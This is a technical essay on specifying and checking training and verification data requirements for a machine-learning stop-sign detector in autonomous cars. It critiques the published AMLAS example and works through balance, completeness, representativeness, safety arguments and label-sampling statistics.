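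### Equal numbers of each sign

DR4 exists in two versions. Paterson and colleagues require an equal number of samples for each road sign in the Highway Code, while Hawkins requires it for each sign in the Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016. The regulations define hundreds of signs, and the Highway Code shows only a selection of them. To satisfy Hawkins's version, a team with a 43-class dataset would have to collect samples of many more kinds of sign.

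Neither version sets a minimum number of images, so one image of each sign would satisfy DR4. Under an exact reading, a dataset with 1,000 images of one sign and 1,001 of another would also fail. Requiring equality can also waste data. If the rarest of the 43 signs had 200 images and the team discarded images of the others to match, it would keep 8,600 of the 52,000.

Paterson and colleagues define balance as having a sufficient number of samples in each class to meet the ML safety requirements. This is better than the example, which asks for equal numbers. MLR1 concerns stop signs and does not imply that the data should contain as many stop signs as deer warning signs. A minimum for each class and a limit on the ratio between the largest and smallest classes would match the definition better.

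In both accounts, the data had too few caution signs for particular kinds of wildlife. The team merged these classes into one and discarded some of the speed-limit signs, which were too numerous. Merging makes the class counts equal, but the detector can no longer tell a deer sign from other wildlife signs. If the merged class has the same 1,209 images as the others and covers five signs, each sign has only about 242 images on average. The team has met a requirement for equal numbers in each class, but DR4 requires equal numbers of each sign.

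Whether classes can be merged safely depends on how the car responds to them. If it slows down by the same amount for every animal, merging the animal classes is safe. Merging speed limits would be dangerous, and misreading a limit can be worse in one direction than the other. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less serious than misreading it as 70. A data requirement could therefore allow a team to merge classes only if the car responds to them in the same way. It could also require the team to record the merger in the component's description, so that the engineers who write the car's decision software know the component no longer distinguishes those classes.

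Balance also applies to features other than the class. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model that predicts acute kidney failure. The patients in its training data were 93.6% male, although hospitals would use the model for both men and women. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the developers should have had a balance requirement for gender.

### Balance and operating frequencies

In the kidney example, data balanced by sex would also resemble the hospital's patients, about half of whom are women. Drivers, however, see some road signs far more often than others. A dataset with equal numbers of each sign does not match how often the car encounters each sign in operation, so a stricter balance requirement can make the data less relevant.

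A mismatch between the sign frequencies in the training data and on the road can change what the detector reports. Suppose stop signs produce a particular blurred red image three times as often as no-entry signs do. A detector trained on equal numbers of both would learn to give that image a 75% chance of being a stop sign. If the car meets ten no-entry signs for every stop sign (an invented ratio), the correct figure is 3 in 13, or 23%, so the detector would report too many false stop signs.

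Training on data with the operating frequencies has the opposite fault, because missing a rare sign barely changes the average loss. A team can train on balanced data and then correct the detector's scores for the operating frequencies, or choose its confidence threshold on data that matches them. Both methods require an estimate of how often each sign occurs in operation.

According to Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, EASA expects evidence of both completeness, which concerns the combinations of parameter values in the data, and representativeness, which concerns their distribution. They propose a procedure for choosing a target distribution for each parameter of the ODD. Engineers first look for representative real-world data, then for data from a reference simulation, then for a physical reason to assume a particular distribution, and finally for expert knowledge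 or an existing standard. If none is available, they flag the parameter as undefined. They record the source in every case.

Stefani and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much the distribution of the data differs from the target distribution. It is the sum over all levels of P × log(P/Q), where P is a level's target share and Q is its share in the dataset. Zero means a perfect match. They suggest that a value below 0.05 is excellent, 0.05 to 0.15 is good, and 0.5 or more means the claim of representativeness is at risk. They present these limits as engineering guidance, not as limits set by a regulator.

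Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of driving takes place without rain, 6% in low rain, 3% in medium rain and 1% in high rain. A dataset with 25% of its images at each level has a divergence of 0.97, which is a bad result. A dataset with no high-rain images, but otherwise close to the target, has a divergence of about 0.08, which counts as good. Stefani and colleagues give an empty level a share of one in a million to keep the result finite. A team that relies on this measure would therefore reject data collected for completeness and accept data with a dangerous gap, so it needs a separate completeness requirement.

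Stefani and colleagues include a separate check for missing combinations, which the team runs after showing that the data are representative. They put it second because images added to correct the distribution would change which combinations are present. But images added to fill a missing combination also change the distribution, so the team may have to repeat both checks. The measure of representativeness also considers only one parameter at a time. If 10% of the images were rainy and 30% were dark, as in real driving, the dataset would match on both parameters even if no image showed rain in the dark.

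Requiring a minimum count for each combination and letting the remaining images follow the operating frequencies resolves most of the conflict. If a dataset of 52,000 stop-sign images had five images of each of the 1,728 combinations, these would take up 8,640 images, or 17% of the dataset. The other 43,360 could follow the operating frequencies. For the rain shares above, the distribution would then barely change, with a divergence of about 0.05, on the border between excellent and good.

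### Different requirements for each dataset

The 2025 paper exempts verification data from balance and completeness, but its template for the data argument does not. If the stop-sign team followed the template and put one image of every combination of conditions and sign classes into each of the three datasets, it would need 3 × 74,304 = 222,912 images. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson write in *Sufficiency of training data* that their guidance also applies to generating verification data, but Hawkins thinks it undesirable to balance verification data the way one balances development data.

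The exemption from balance is sensible, because a set with equal numbers of each kind of image would contain too many easy ones. The exemption from completeness goes too far. Hawkins and colleagues require verification evidence to demonstrate coverage of the dimensions of variation and their combinations. If the verification data contain no foggy images, nobody can show that the detector meets MLR2 in fog. In aviation, the exemption would also conflict with EASA's objectives, which Stefani and colleagues describe as requiring test data to cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness and representativeness.

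Verification data must also support two kinds of claim. SR1 and SR2 limit how often the detector fails in ordinary driving, so measuring them requires data with the same mix of conditions as ordinary driving. MLR2 requires good performance in difficult conditions, which are rare in ordinary driving. A data set with too many difficult images would give a misleading figure for SR1. Suppose half of the verification images show thick fog, and the detector finds 90% of the signs in fog and 98% of the others. It finds 94% overall and appears to fail SR1. If thick fog accounts for only 2% of driving, the detector would find 97.8% of signs on the road.

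The simplest solution is to split the verification data into a representative part and a difficult part and report results for each separately. The table proposes requirements for each dataset. The thresholds are illustrative, apart from the 59 signs calculated earlier.

| Dataset | Balance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Development data | At least 500 images of each sign to which the car responds differently, with no class more than four times as large as the smallest | For stop signs, every viable pair of levels in at least 100 images, and every viable set of three levels in at least five |
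| Internal test data | The same limit on the ratio between classes | For stop signs, every viable pair of levels on at least 59 different signs |
| Verification data, representative part | Signs and sign-free frames in the proportions of ordinary driving | At least 600 different stop signs, on routes chosen at random from the ODD |
| Verification data, difficult part | None | Every viable pair of levels, and every dangerous combination on the experts' list, on at least 59 different signs |

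The figure of 600 signs comes from the earlier example, where the car may miss one sign in 200. To show with 95% confidence that the detector meets this limit, the team must test it on 598 signs without a miss. At 200 signs per 1,000 miles, they would have to film about 3,000 miles of driving. The footage would also provide plenty of sign-free frames for SR2.

The internal test data in the published example would not meet this requirement. Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images in each class, which would be about 242 stop signs if the classes were equal. That is only enough for 59 images in each of four conditions, such as the four levels of rain, even if every image showed a different sign. The team would need at least 944 images to cover every pair of conditions. It can use fewer by accepting a lower confidence level for internal tests, since the verification data will provide the final evidence.

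A team will probably have to create some of the images artificially, as the stop-sign team did when it had too few with heavy rain. The requirements should therefore specify what counts as a separate sample. If the team adds rain to one photograph in 59 different ways, it still has only one sign, and a detector that recognises the sign in the original will probably recognise it in most of the copies. If the developers and the verifiers use the same tool to add rain, the detector may learn to handle the tool's version of rain, and the verification data would not reveal that it fails in real rain. The verifiers should use a different tool and include enough real images of heavy rain to check whether the detector performs equally well in real and artificial rain.

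## Justifying that the data requirements are sufficient

Checking a dataset against the team's list of requirements doesn't show whether the list is too short or its limits too weak. The team also has to argue that data meeting the requirements would be good enough, and in AMLAS that argument has its own place in the safety case.

### The data argument in AMLAS

AMLAS presents the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which engineers divide a claim into smaller claims until evidence supports each one.

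| Claim | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G3.1 | The data for developing and verifying the model are sufficient | G3.2 and G3.3 |
| G3.2 | The data requirements are sufficient to make an acceptable model possible | Data requirements justification report |
| G3.3 | The datasets meet the data requirements | G3.4 to G3.7 |
| G3.4 | The data meet the relevance requirements | Relevance validation results |
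| G3.5 | The data meet the completeness requirements | Completeness validation results |
| G3.6 | The data meet the accuracy requirements | Accuracy validation results |
| G3.7 | The data meet the balance requirements | Balance validation results |

The table numbers the first three claims as Hawkins and colleagues do. Paterson and colleagues' 2025 diagram labels G3.2 and G3.3 as G2.2 and G2.3, but also uses G2.2 for the claim that the model satisfies its safety requirements. A team that copies the diagram should correct the labels, or its cross-references may lead to the wrong claim.

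G3.2 is the claim that the data requirements are sufficient. Its only support is the justification report, whose contents Hawkins and colleagues leave largely open. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) explain why such a claim is necessary. Engineers often show that something has a property, such as being adequate, by showing that it meets a set of requirements. This is legitimate only if the requirements capture the property, so engineers also need to claim that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. G3.2 is that claim for the data requirements.

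Hawkins and colleagues accept that data alone cannot guarantee an acceptable model, so G3.2 claims only that one is possible. To be useful, this claim has to cover every dataset that meets the requirements. If it meant only that at least one such dataset would allow an acceptable model, it would hold even for an empty list of requirements, because a team with no requirements might still happen to collect excellent data.

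If the team trains a detector that passes all its tests, it has shown that its dataset can produce an acceptable model. Another team could meet the same data requirements with different images and fail. The tests may also leave out conditions that the requirements leave out. If nobody thought of snow, the development and verification data need not include any, and the detector can pass without ever processing a snowy image.

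Teams also need to justify the kinds of requirement they consider, and AMLAS's diagram has a separate box for this. AMLAS uses four properties, while ISO/PAS 8800 names nine, according to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025): accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence means that no information leaks between datasets. AMLAS has no equivalent property, although it does require the team to hide the verification data from the developers.

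Testing on data that is independent of the training data can change the results considerably. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study of networks that draw road maps from sensor data. In two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, the training and test data share locations. When the researchers split the data by location, performance dropped significantly, and they found that some earlier conclusions about network design might be misleading. A team building a stop-sign detector that filmed the same junctions for development and testing could conclude that its requirements were sufficient when the detector had only learned those junctions.

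### Expert review

Reviewers can look for reasons to doubt the claim, which Bloomfield and colleagues call defeaters. For data, their list includes too few samples, too little diversity, validation data that do not match the application, irrelevant features that dominate what the model learns, and deliberately corrupted datasets. They suggest mitigations for each. For too few samples, they suggest calculating early how much data the safety and risk targets require.

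The five published requirements for the stop-sign detector do badly in such a review. None of them sets a minimum number of different signs, and none addresses corruption. Reviewers can show this weakness by inventing the worst dataset that would still comply. A team could photograph one example of each of the 43 signs from 10 metres away, use software to add every viable combination of conditions, and draw each box around the whole frame. If the team's camera also matched the vehicle's, the dataset would arguably meet all five requirements, because it would contain only UK signs, equal numbers of each, every combination of conditions, and boxes that enclose the entire sign. But a detector trained on it would be useless.

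Before collecting any data, the team can ask reviewers to invent a dataset that meets every data requirement but still isn't good enough. This takes little effort, and one such dataset refutes the claim that the requirements are sufficient. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends on who the reviewers were and how long they tried. The justification report should therefore include the datasets that reviewers invented and the changes the team made in response.

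Reviewers may focus on the form of each requirement rather than on whether the requirements are sufficient. In a worked example by Abbaspour and colleagues, reviewers check that each requirement is unambiguous, feasible and verifiable, and that it traces to a requirement on the AI system. One requirement calls for at least 10,000 fully annotated images for training and validation. The reviewers are supposed to ensure that this number is statistically adequate for the operating domain, but the example includes no calculation. A requirement for 1,000 images would be just as clear and traceable. Pai's figure of 26,393 test samples is more convincing because he derives it from a failure probability and a stated confidence level.

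### Analysing the dataset for insufficiencies

Hawkins's summary of ISO/PAS 8800 lists no required data document like the report that supports G3.2. The nearest equivalent is the dataset safety analysis, in which engineers start with an insufficiency and identify its cause, its effect on a safety requirement and a countermeasure. Abbaspour and colleagues compare four established methods for this analysis. The table shows how each could uncover a lack of heavy-rain images (these applications are not from their paper).

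| Method | How engineers proceed | Heavy-rain example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the plan | "Less" prompts them to ask what happens with fewer rainy images | Takes much labour and depends on expert judgement |
| Fault tree analysis | Start from a hazard and work back to its causes | A missed sign leads back to a detector that never saw heavy rain | Covers only hazards that someone has already identified |
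| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Ask how each component or step could fail and what would follow | Labellers skip signs blurred by rain | Takes many resources and may miss interactions between failures |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Look for unsafe decisions in the system that builds and uses the data | A manager ends filming before the wet season | Needs expertise and produces many scenarios to rank |

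Abbaspour and colleagues recommend using all four methods, with HAZOP and STPA at the requirements and design stages. These two are the most useful for G3.2 because the team can apply them while the requirements are still easy to change.

A complete row for the heavy-rain problem might contain the following entries, in which all the figures are invented:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Insufficiency | The development data show only 12 different stop signs in heavy rain |
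| Cause | Camera crews cancelled filming on days with heavy rain |
| Effect | The detector misses half the signs in heavy rain, which violates MLR2 and could lead the car to enter a junction without stopping |
| Countermeasure for the data | Film at least 400 different stop signs in heavy rain, and schedule filming in the wettest months |
| Countermeasure for the vehicle | Until the data exist, hand over control or stop safely when the rain sensor reports heavy rain |
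| Check | Measure the miss rate on at least 59 other signs in real heavy rain |

If the car passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles and 1% of its driving is in heavy rain, it passes about two signs in heavy rain. Missing half of them means one missed sign, which is all that the earlier example allows in 1,000 miles, but the overall detection rate would fall by only half a percentage point.

The right countermeasure depends on why images are missing. If the crews stayed at home in the wet season, the team can send them out. But if software discards images that are too murky, filming in the wet season won't help, because the software would discard the new images too. The vehicle would also reject such images on the road, so the team would need to make it stop safely when it does, or loosen the rejection rule.

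The published stop-sign example includes only parts of such a row. Neither Hawkins nor Paterson and colleagues explain why heavy-rain images were missing or report how much adding synthetic ones improved the detector.

Countermeasures can cause new insufficiencies. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model that must distinguish safe from hazardous situations. Its training data include simulated scenes, in which hazards are more common, so the model may fit the simulator's image artefacts instead of the real difference between the classes. The stop-sign team could make the same mistake if it added artificial rain only to stop signs because the safety requirements concern only those. The detector might then treat the artificial streaks as evidence of a stop sign. The requirement should therefore be to add artificial rain to every kind of sign and to frames without signs.

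Abbaspour and colleagues' example of shadows shows how easily a row can be wrong. It begins with a system that mistakes shadows for obstacles, which would make a car brake for no reason. The hazard analysis then refers to pedestrians hidden by high-contrast lighting, whom a car might hit. The first error needs images of empty roads with strong shadows, and the second needs images of people standing in shadow. As a countermeasure, the engineers generate artificial shadow scenes and add them to the test data. This would help to reveal the failure, but the model would learn from the new scenes only if the engineers also added some to the training data.

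### Training with a requirement unmet

Experiments can show whether a requirement affects the model. To test the heavy-rain requirement, the team trains one detector on the full dataset and another on a version without heavy rain, then compares their miss rates on the same signs in real heavy rain. The team should replace the removed images with others so that both detectors train on the same amount of data. It should train each version several times, because training involves chance and, as Paterson and colleagues note, every trained model is distinct.

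Suppose the full detector misses 5% of signs in heavy rain and the other detector misses 10%. If the other detector also misses every sign that the full detector misses, the team needs about 160 test signs for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If each detector misses some signs that the other finds, the team needs more test signs.

Published evidence shows that some data properties matter less than one might expect. Engineers often compress large driving datasets to save storage, which loses some detail. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend training models on the original data and on the compressed data, then comparing their scores. They cite studies in which researchers compressed images significantly without measurably reducing accuracy, and in some cases moderate compression even improved performance on new data. Banning compressed images entirely might therefore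 add cost without improving the model. However, an average score can hide worse performance on rare cases, so Abbaspour and colleagues also call for tests on specific scenarios.

The measurements also have to be good enough to show the effect. Poor test labels could hide a real difference between two detectors, as the majority labels did in Krause and colleagues' study, and the team might then drop a useful requirement.

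If removing rainy images makes the detector worse, the team has shown that the requirement for them is useful, and perhaps necessary. This doesn't show that the whole list of requirements is sufficient, because every detector in the experiment was trained without any data that the list omits.

The team can test sufficiency more directly by removing a condition it knows about from the training data, such as all images with any rain, and then testing the detector on that condition. If the detector still finds 94% of signs in the rain, compared with 96% when trained on rainy images, it has coped with one unfamiliar condition. Repeating this for fog, glare and damage would suggest how badly it might do in a condition that really is missing from the list. If performance drops sharply each time, it matters a great deal that the list is complete. Good results would not prove that the detector can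 handle snow, which may change a sign's appearance in ways that rain and fog do not.

### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a model's error against the amount of training data. The stop-sign team could use one to set the minimum number of heavy-rain signs, as discussed under completeness, and also to check whether a larger number would be enough.

Suppose the miss rate in heavy rain is 20% with 50 signs, 14% with 100, 10% with 200 and 7% with 400. Each doubling multiplies the miss rate by about 0.7, so 800 signs should reduce it to about 5%. This supports requiring 800, though the team still has to collect them and check the miss rate. If the miss rates were 20%, 15%, 13% and 12.5%, the curve would flatten well above 5%, and more images of the same kind would probably not help. The cause might be inaccurate labels, an unsuitable network, or images in which the rain hides the sign completely.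 The team would then have to change a different requirement or the design.

A flat learning curve justifies a minimum number of examples only if it has flattened below the target miss rate. The team should also work out how precisely it has measured each point on the curve. If the detector misses seven of 100 test signs, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is about 3% to 14%, so a difference between measured rates of 7% and 10% may be chance.

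Learning curves, like the experiments with missing requirements, depend on the test data. In the published example, Hawkins takes the development and internal test data from the same German collection. A curve from those data would show how quickly the detector learns German conditions, but not whether the collection lacks something found on UK roads.

### Results for each condition

The team can test one detector separately in each condition instead of retraining. The conditions where it performs poorly show where to look for missing data requirements, such as the bright sunlight in which Hawkins and colleagues describe a cluster of errors. They note that a model can fail on new data because the development data do not cover some feature, or because the model is not robust to small changes in its input. More sunny images would help with a gap in coverage, but a model that is sensitive to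 noise may need a different training method.

In their earlier example of hands-off driving, Abbaspour and colleagues require that the accuracy of the component that recognises suitable roads vary by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between wet and dry roads. A similar limit would keep the stop-sign team from hiding poor results in rain behind good results in dry weather. The team would also need to set a minimum performance for each condition, because a detector that finds only half the signs everywhere would meet a limit on differences. Checking the limit takes a lot of data, because the team would need about 1,140 different signs in each of the two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 4%.

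In the stop-sign sources' example of a robustness test, testers add increasing amounts of artificial haze to the verification images and measure the mean average precision at each level. Hawkins reports a limit of 0.5 for the selected model, but the same limit appears in a graph that Paterson and colleagues present as illustrative, so it may be more useful as an example of the method than as a measurement.

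Both accounts use DeepCert, which can also prove mathematically that haze below some level will not change the class the network assigns to a given image. These proofs cover only the images in the verification set, and only the class, not the position of the box. Paterson and colleagues therefore suggest a separate method for verifying robustness to missed detections. Neither method would prove that the network achieves a mean average precision of 0.9 on roads the team has not filmed.

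Paterson and colleagues argue that the detector meets its robustness requirement if a haze level of 0.5 is more than it would meet in normal operation. To check this, the team needs to convert the haze level into visibility. Neither source does this, but a simple model gives a rough answer. Suppose that at level 0.5 the software makes each pixel half original image and half fog. In real fog, light from an object fades exponentially with distance, and meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of a beam of light remains. If half the light remains at distance d, the visibility is d × ln(0.05)/ln(0.5), or about 4.3d.

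A haze level of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away, and to much thicker fog, with a visibility of about 86 metres, for a sign 20 metres away. Fog with a visibility of 200 metres would be too thick for the detector at 80 metres, and it is common enough that a UK car will encounter it. On this estimate, the condition in Paterson and colleagues' argument fails for distant signs if the car operates in such fog.

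Hawkins lists several possible responses when verification reveals a weakness, including refining the requirements, changing the design, adding data, and agreeing that the car will operate only up to a certain level of fog. To help choose among these, the team could add development images with haze levels between 0.5 and 0.7 and retrain the detector. If the new detector reaches 0.9 at a level of 0.6, the team has evidence for a data requirement that covers those levels. If the limit stays at 0.5, the fog may hide too much, and the team should restrict the car to lighter fog instead.

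The restriction could be a speed limit. With a visibility of 100 metres, half the light from a sign remains at about 23 metres. A car braking at 2.5 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 10.7 metres per second, or 24 mph, if it starts braking immediately. The real limit would be lower because the car also needs time to confirm the sign over several frames. When a component meets its requirements in only part of its input space, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle, which would have to impose the limit.

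Developers who learn from verification that their model fails in thick fog also learn something about the hidden verification data. The verifiers should therefore report only the condition and the miss rate, without any images, and collect new foggy images before testing the next version. Otherwise, after several rounds, the requirements may suit the verification set better than they suit real driving conditions.

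### Pretrained models

The stop-sign team started from a network originally trained for an autonomous truck, which leaves a gap in the data argument. This technique, called transfer learning, needs less computing, but the truck's images still affect the finished detector. The seven claims cover only the team's own three datasets, not the truck's images.

AMLAS deals with the choice to use the truck network in the next stage, model learning. There the team argues that the type of model, its parameters and the development process are appropriate, with the model development log as evidence for all three claims. The team chose the truck network because the driving scenes are similar, which is a good reason to expect faster training. But that similarity doesn't show whether the truck's labellers drew boxes around hidden parts of signs, as DR3 requires, or whether the truck's camera was high enough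 to show signs from a different angle.

The team can ask the truck's developers for a description of their cameras, countries, operating conditions and labelling rules, and check it against its own requirements. It can also train a second detector from random parameters on the same stop-sign data and compare the two in each condition. If the detector based on the truck network does at least as well in every condition, the truck's images have probably done no harm in the conditions tested. If it does worse in any condition, that would suggest it has kept something unsuitable from its training on the truck's images. Training from scratch removes the saving that justified transfer learning, but the team needs to do it only for this comparison.

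The truck's training images may include some of the verification images, especially if both teams used public datasets. If the team has the truck's images, it can look for near-copies with perceptual hashing, which gives each image a short code that changes little when the image changes little. If it doesn't, it could try membership inference, which aims to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. Abbaspour and colleagues mention both methods. A simpler safeguard is to film the verification data after the truck network is finished.

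Pretraining also affects the experimental evidence. Suppose the team removes all heavy-rain images from its development data and the detector does no worse. The requirement for heavy-rain images may be unnecessary, or the truck network may have learned to recognise signs in the rain during pretraining. In the second case, the team's data are sufficient only with that network, and a later team using the same data requirements with a different network would have to repeat the experiments. The justification report should therefore identify the network and its version.

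Foundation models make this problem larger. These networks are trained on very broad data, and developers then adapt them to many tasks. Abbaspour and colleagues describe several ways car developers use them. Some label images with SAM 2, a model that outlines objects, which has cut manual labelling work by up to 33–36% with nearly the same accuracy as manual labels. Others search recordings for scenes that match a written description, or generate artificial scenes. Developers also use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images directly into a path for the car to follow.

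A foundation model that only helps to prepare data can still cause gaps in it. If the model rarely recognises stop signs in heavy rain, a search for such scenes will return few results, and the team may conclude that its recordings contain few. If the team uses the same model to label the test data and as the starting point for the detector, the labels and the detector may miss the same signs, and the detector would still score well. People should therefore label at least a sample of the test images without the model's suggestions, particularly in the conditions where the detector is weakest.

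When a component includes a foundation model, the model's users will usually be unable to check its original training data against their requirements. They can still write requirements for the data they use to adapt and test the model, and claim that these are sufficient for that particular version. The evidence would have to come mainly from experiments and from results in each condition. An unannounced update could therefore invalidate the argument, so the users' contract with the supplier should require notice of any change and access to the old version until they have repeated the tests.

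## Checking a dataset against its requirements

A tester can check the braking formula by entering a speed and a distance and comparing the result with the right answer. Some data requirements are just as easy to check, and the check is more thorough because a program can examine every image in a dataset, whereas a software tester can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Other requirements depend on how a person judges an image, and two people may disagree.

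Abbaspour and colleagues report that verification under ISO/PAS 8800 requires objective evidence. The evidence a team can get depends on the kind of check.

| Kind of check | Examples | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script run on every sample | Resolution, exposure time, sensor type | A list of every image that fails | Covers only what the files record |
| Counting metadata | Images of each sign, stop signs in heavy rain | A number to compare with the minimum | Wrong tags give wrong counts |
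| Inspecting a random sample | Class and position of boxes, missing boxes, weather tags | An upper limit on the error rate | Rare errors escape, and inspectors make mistakes |
| Judgement | "Sufficiently representative" | Reviewers' opinions and reasons | Other reviewers may decide differently |

### Scripts, counts and judgement

Checking a dataset with a script gives the evidence closest to that of a software test. The script compares the resolution of each file with the required value, and anyone who reruns it on the same files gets the same list of exceptions. Abbaspour and colleagues mention TensorFlow Data Validation, a tool that compares records with a written schema and flags missing fields and values outside the permitted range. A script cannot check the height of the camera if nobody recorded it, so the team has to list the fields it will need before filming starts.

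Counting works well for balance and completeness once someone has tagged every image with its rain, fog and other conditions. However, errors in the tags can hide a shortfall. Suppose the team needs 59 different signs in heavy rain and counts 62. If one in ten of those heavy-rain tags is wrong, only about 56 of the signs qualify. The team should inspect a sample of the tags before it relies on the count.

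The team can't use a script to decide whether images are "sufficiently representative". It can replace part of the judgement with measured tolerances, as in the earlier table for a car camera, and test the rest with a blind comparison. Reviewers see 100 pairs of pictures of similar roads, one from the vehicle's camera and one from the dataset, and pick the vehicle's. Guessing gives about 50 right answers, so 59 or more would be good evidence that the two sources look different. However, a visible difference may not affect the detector, which can also react to differences that people don't notice, so reviewers still have to interpret the result.

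Paterson and colleagues want the team to consider the gap between the samples and the real world at this stage, as well as check the written requirements. Even when a dataset passes every scripted check and count, the team therefore still has to judge that gap and record its judgement.

### How many labels to inspect

Only people can reliably judge whether a bounding box is correct. Inspecting all 52,000 images in the stop-sign example would mean repeating much of the labelling, so the team has to inspect a random sample and decide what it shows about the whole dataset.

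If the inspectors find no error in 299 randomly chosen labels, the team can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. The arithmetic is the same as for a detector that must find 99% of signs (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%). Allowing one error requires 473 labels, and allowing two requires 628. The team has to choose one of these plans before it starts, because drawing more labels after a bad result weakens the claim.

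Allowing an error is often sensible. If the check covers 299 labels and allows no errors, a dataset with 0.1% of its labels wrong has a 26% chance of failing. If it covers 473 labels and allows one error, that chance falls to 8%.

The claim applies only to the population the team sampled. If all 43 classes are the same size, 299 random labels include about seven stop signs. Seven correct labels rule out only error rates above about 35%, so the team needs a separate sample of 299 stop signs. It also needs to check partly hidden signs separately. If 100 of the 52,000 labels are for partly hidden stop signs and all 100 have the wrong box, a random sample of 299 labels has a 56% chance of including none of them. With so few hidden signs, the team should inspect them all.

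The inspectors should sample whole frames as well as individual boxes, because someone who looks only at existing boxes will never see a missing one. Inspectors will also overlook some errors, as the single specialists did in the study of retinal photographs. If an inspector misses a quarter of the errors, the sample has to grow from 299 to 398 labels. The team can estimate the miss rate by planting 50 wrong labels in the sample and counting how many the inspector reports.

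### The published checks on the stop-sign data

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues give a short example answer to each of the five stop-sign requirements. A real project's records would be longer, but other teams may copy the form of these answers.

| Requirement | Published answer | Check it needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR1, images representative of the vehicle's camera | Another camera, with comparable performance and identical resolution | Script and judgement | Supported only for resolution |
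| DR2, only signs found on UK roads | Search the German images and remove those with irrelevant signs | Search of labels and inspection | Probably met, but it leaves gaps in the data |
| DR3, boxes contain the whole sign | Trained staff and random sampling | Inspection of a sample | Undecided without a result |
| DR4, equal numbers of each sign | Merge wildlife signs and discard some speed-limit signs | Counting | Not met as written |
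| DR5, every viable combination of conditions | Map images to conditions and add synthetic heavy rain | Counting and inspection | Not shown |

A script can confirm the resolution for DR1. It can't check "comparable", because the answer identifies neither camera and gives no performance figures. The answer also leaves out the mounting position, which Hawkins lists as part of DR1. A reviewer should also check whether the images are whole frames. Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images in each class, as if each image showed one sign, but a frame from a real road often shows several. The detector has to find signs in whole frames, so images cropped around single signs would fail DR1 whichever camera took them.

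Checking the dataset against DR2 is the most like ordinary verification. Someone compares the list of classes with the UK regulations and removes images of signs that aren't in them. They must also search for unlabelled signs in the background, which the list doesn't include. A reviewer who reads DR2 literally might remove more images than the team expects. For example, the German give-way sign lacks the words "GIVE WAY" that appear on the British one, so on that reading it isn't found on UK roads.

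Neither source discusses UK signs that German roads lack. Those signs can't violate DR2, which only excludes images, but a script that compared the regulations with the dataset's classes would list each one as a failure of DR4. The published answer to DR4 covers only the classes already in the dataset. A count that starts from the data can't reveal a class with no images, so the team has to start from the list in the requirement.

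For DR3, the labellers' training is a reason to expect few errors, but it doesn't show how many there are. The random sampling could show this, but neither source gives a sample size, an error limit or a result. Paterson and colleagues also describe training in labelling partly obscured "vehicles", where Hawkins has signs. This is probably a mistake, but an auditor would have to ask about it.

A script can speed up the inspection for DR3 by listing every stop-sign box whose shorter side is less than 80% of its longer side. A stop sign is as wide as it is tall, so a box around the whole sign is nearly square unless the sign is turned away from the camera. A person then checks whether the labeller left a hidden part of the sign out of each listed box.

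For DR4, the count revealed the shortage of wildlife signs, but the team then merged the classes, which made the dataset pass without fixing the shortage. Even where merging is safe, the team should change the requirement first and record why, or leave DR4 unmet and justify the shortfall, as AMLAS allows. Either way, later readers can see that the detector doesn't distinguish these signs.

For DR5, the team reported too few samples with high levels of rain. DR5 sets no minimum number, so the team must have used a threshold that it didn't write down, and a second tester could not repeat the decision. The result also covers only rain, while DR5 concerns combinations of conditions. A dataset with 300 images in heavy rain and 300 in thick fog may contain none with both. Both sources list each image's conditions in its own table row, so the team could count the combinations from the same table.

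Synthetic images need their own checks. DR1 covers "all images used", so the artificial rain has to resemble real rain as the vehicle's camera records it. Hawkins inspects a random sample of the images made with generative AI, but again reports no numbers. The metadata should record whether each image is real or synthetic and which photograph it came from, so that a script can exclude altered copies when counting different signs.

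The changes also affect one another. Removing foreign signs alters the balance between classes, and discarding speed-limit signs may remove the only images of them in heavy rain. The stop-sign team should therefore rerun every script and count on the final version of each dataset, just as software developers rerun all their tests after a change. This takes almost no effort, and the team only has to repeat the inspection for new or altered images.

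### Test cases for size and occlusion

Abbaspour and colleagues apply ordinary software test methods to three example requirements. One, which they check by review, calls for at least 2,200 frames in the real-world test dataset. A camera running at 10 frames per second records that many in less than four minutes, so one short drive would satisfy the requirement.

Another requirement calls for at least 10,000 fully annotated images to train and validate a model that assigns a class to every pixel. Abbaspour and colleagues test this requirement using equivalence classes, groups of inputs that a program should treat alike. The third requires annotated samples of pedestrians who are no more than 70% hidden. They test it using boundary values, the inputs at and just beside a limit, where programming mistakes are common.

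| Requirement | Cases that should pass | Cases that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10,000 images, all fully annotated | 11,000, 12,500 and 15,000 images, all annotated | 9,000, 7,500 and 5,000 images, all annotated; 11,000 images with 9,500 annotated |
| Pedestrians no more than 70% hidden | 70.0%, 69.9% and 69.8% | 70.1% and 70.2%; 70.0% where someone determined the figure incorrectly |

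These cases mainly test the checking tool. They can be run without collecting 12,500 images because the tool takes two numbers and returns a pass or a fail. Ordinary test methods suit the tool well because it is ordinary software. It is worth testing because a faulty tool could approve a faulty dataset.

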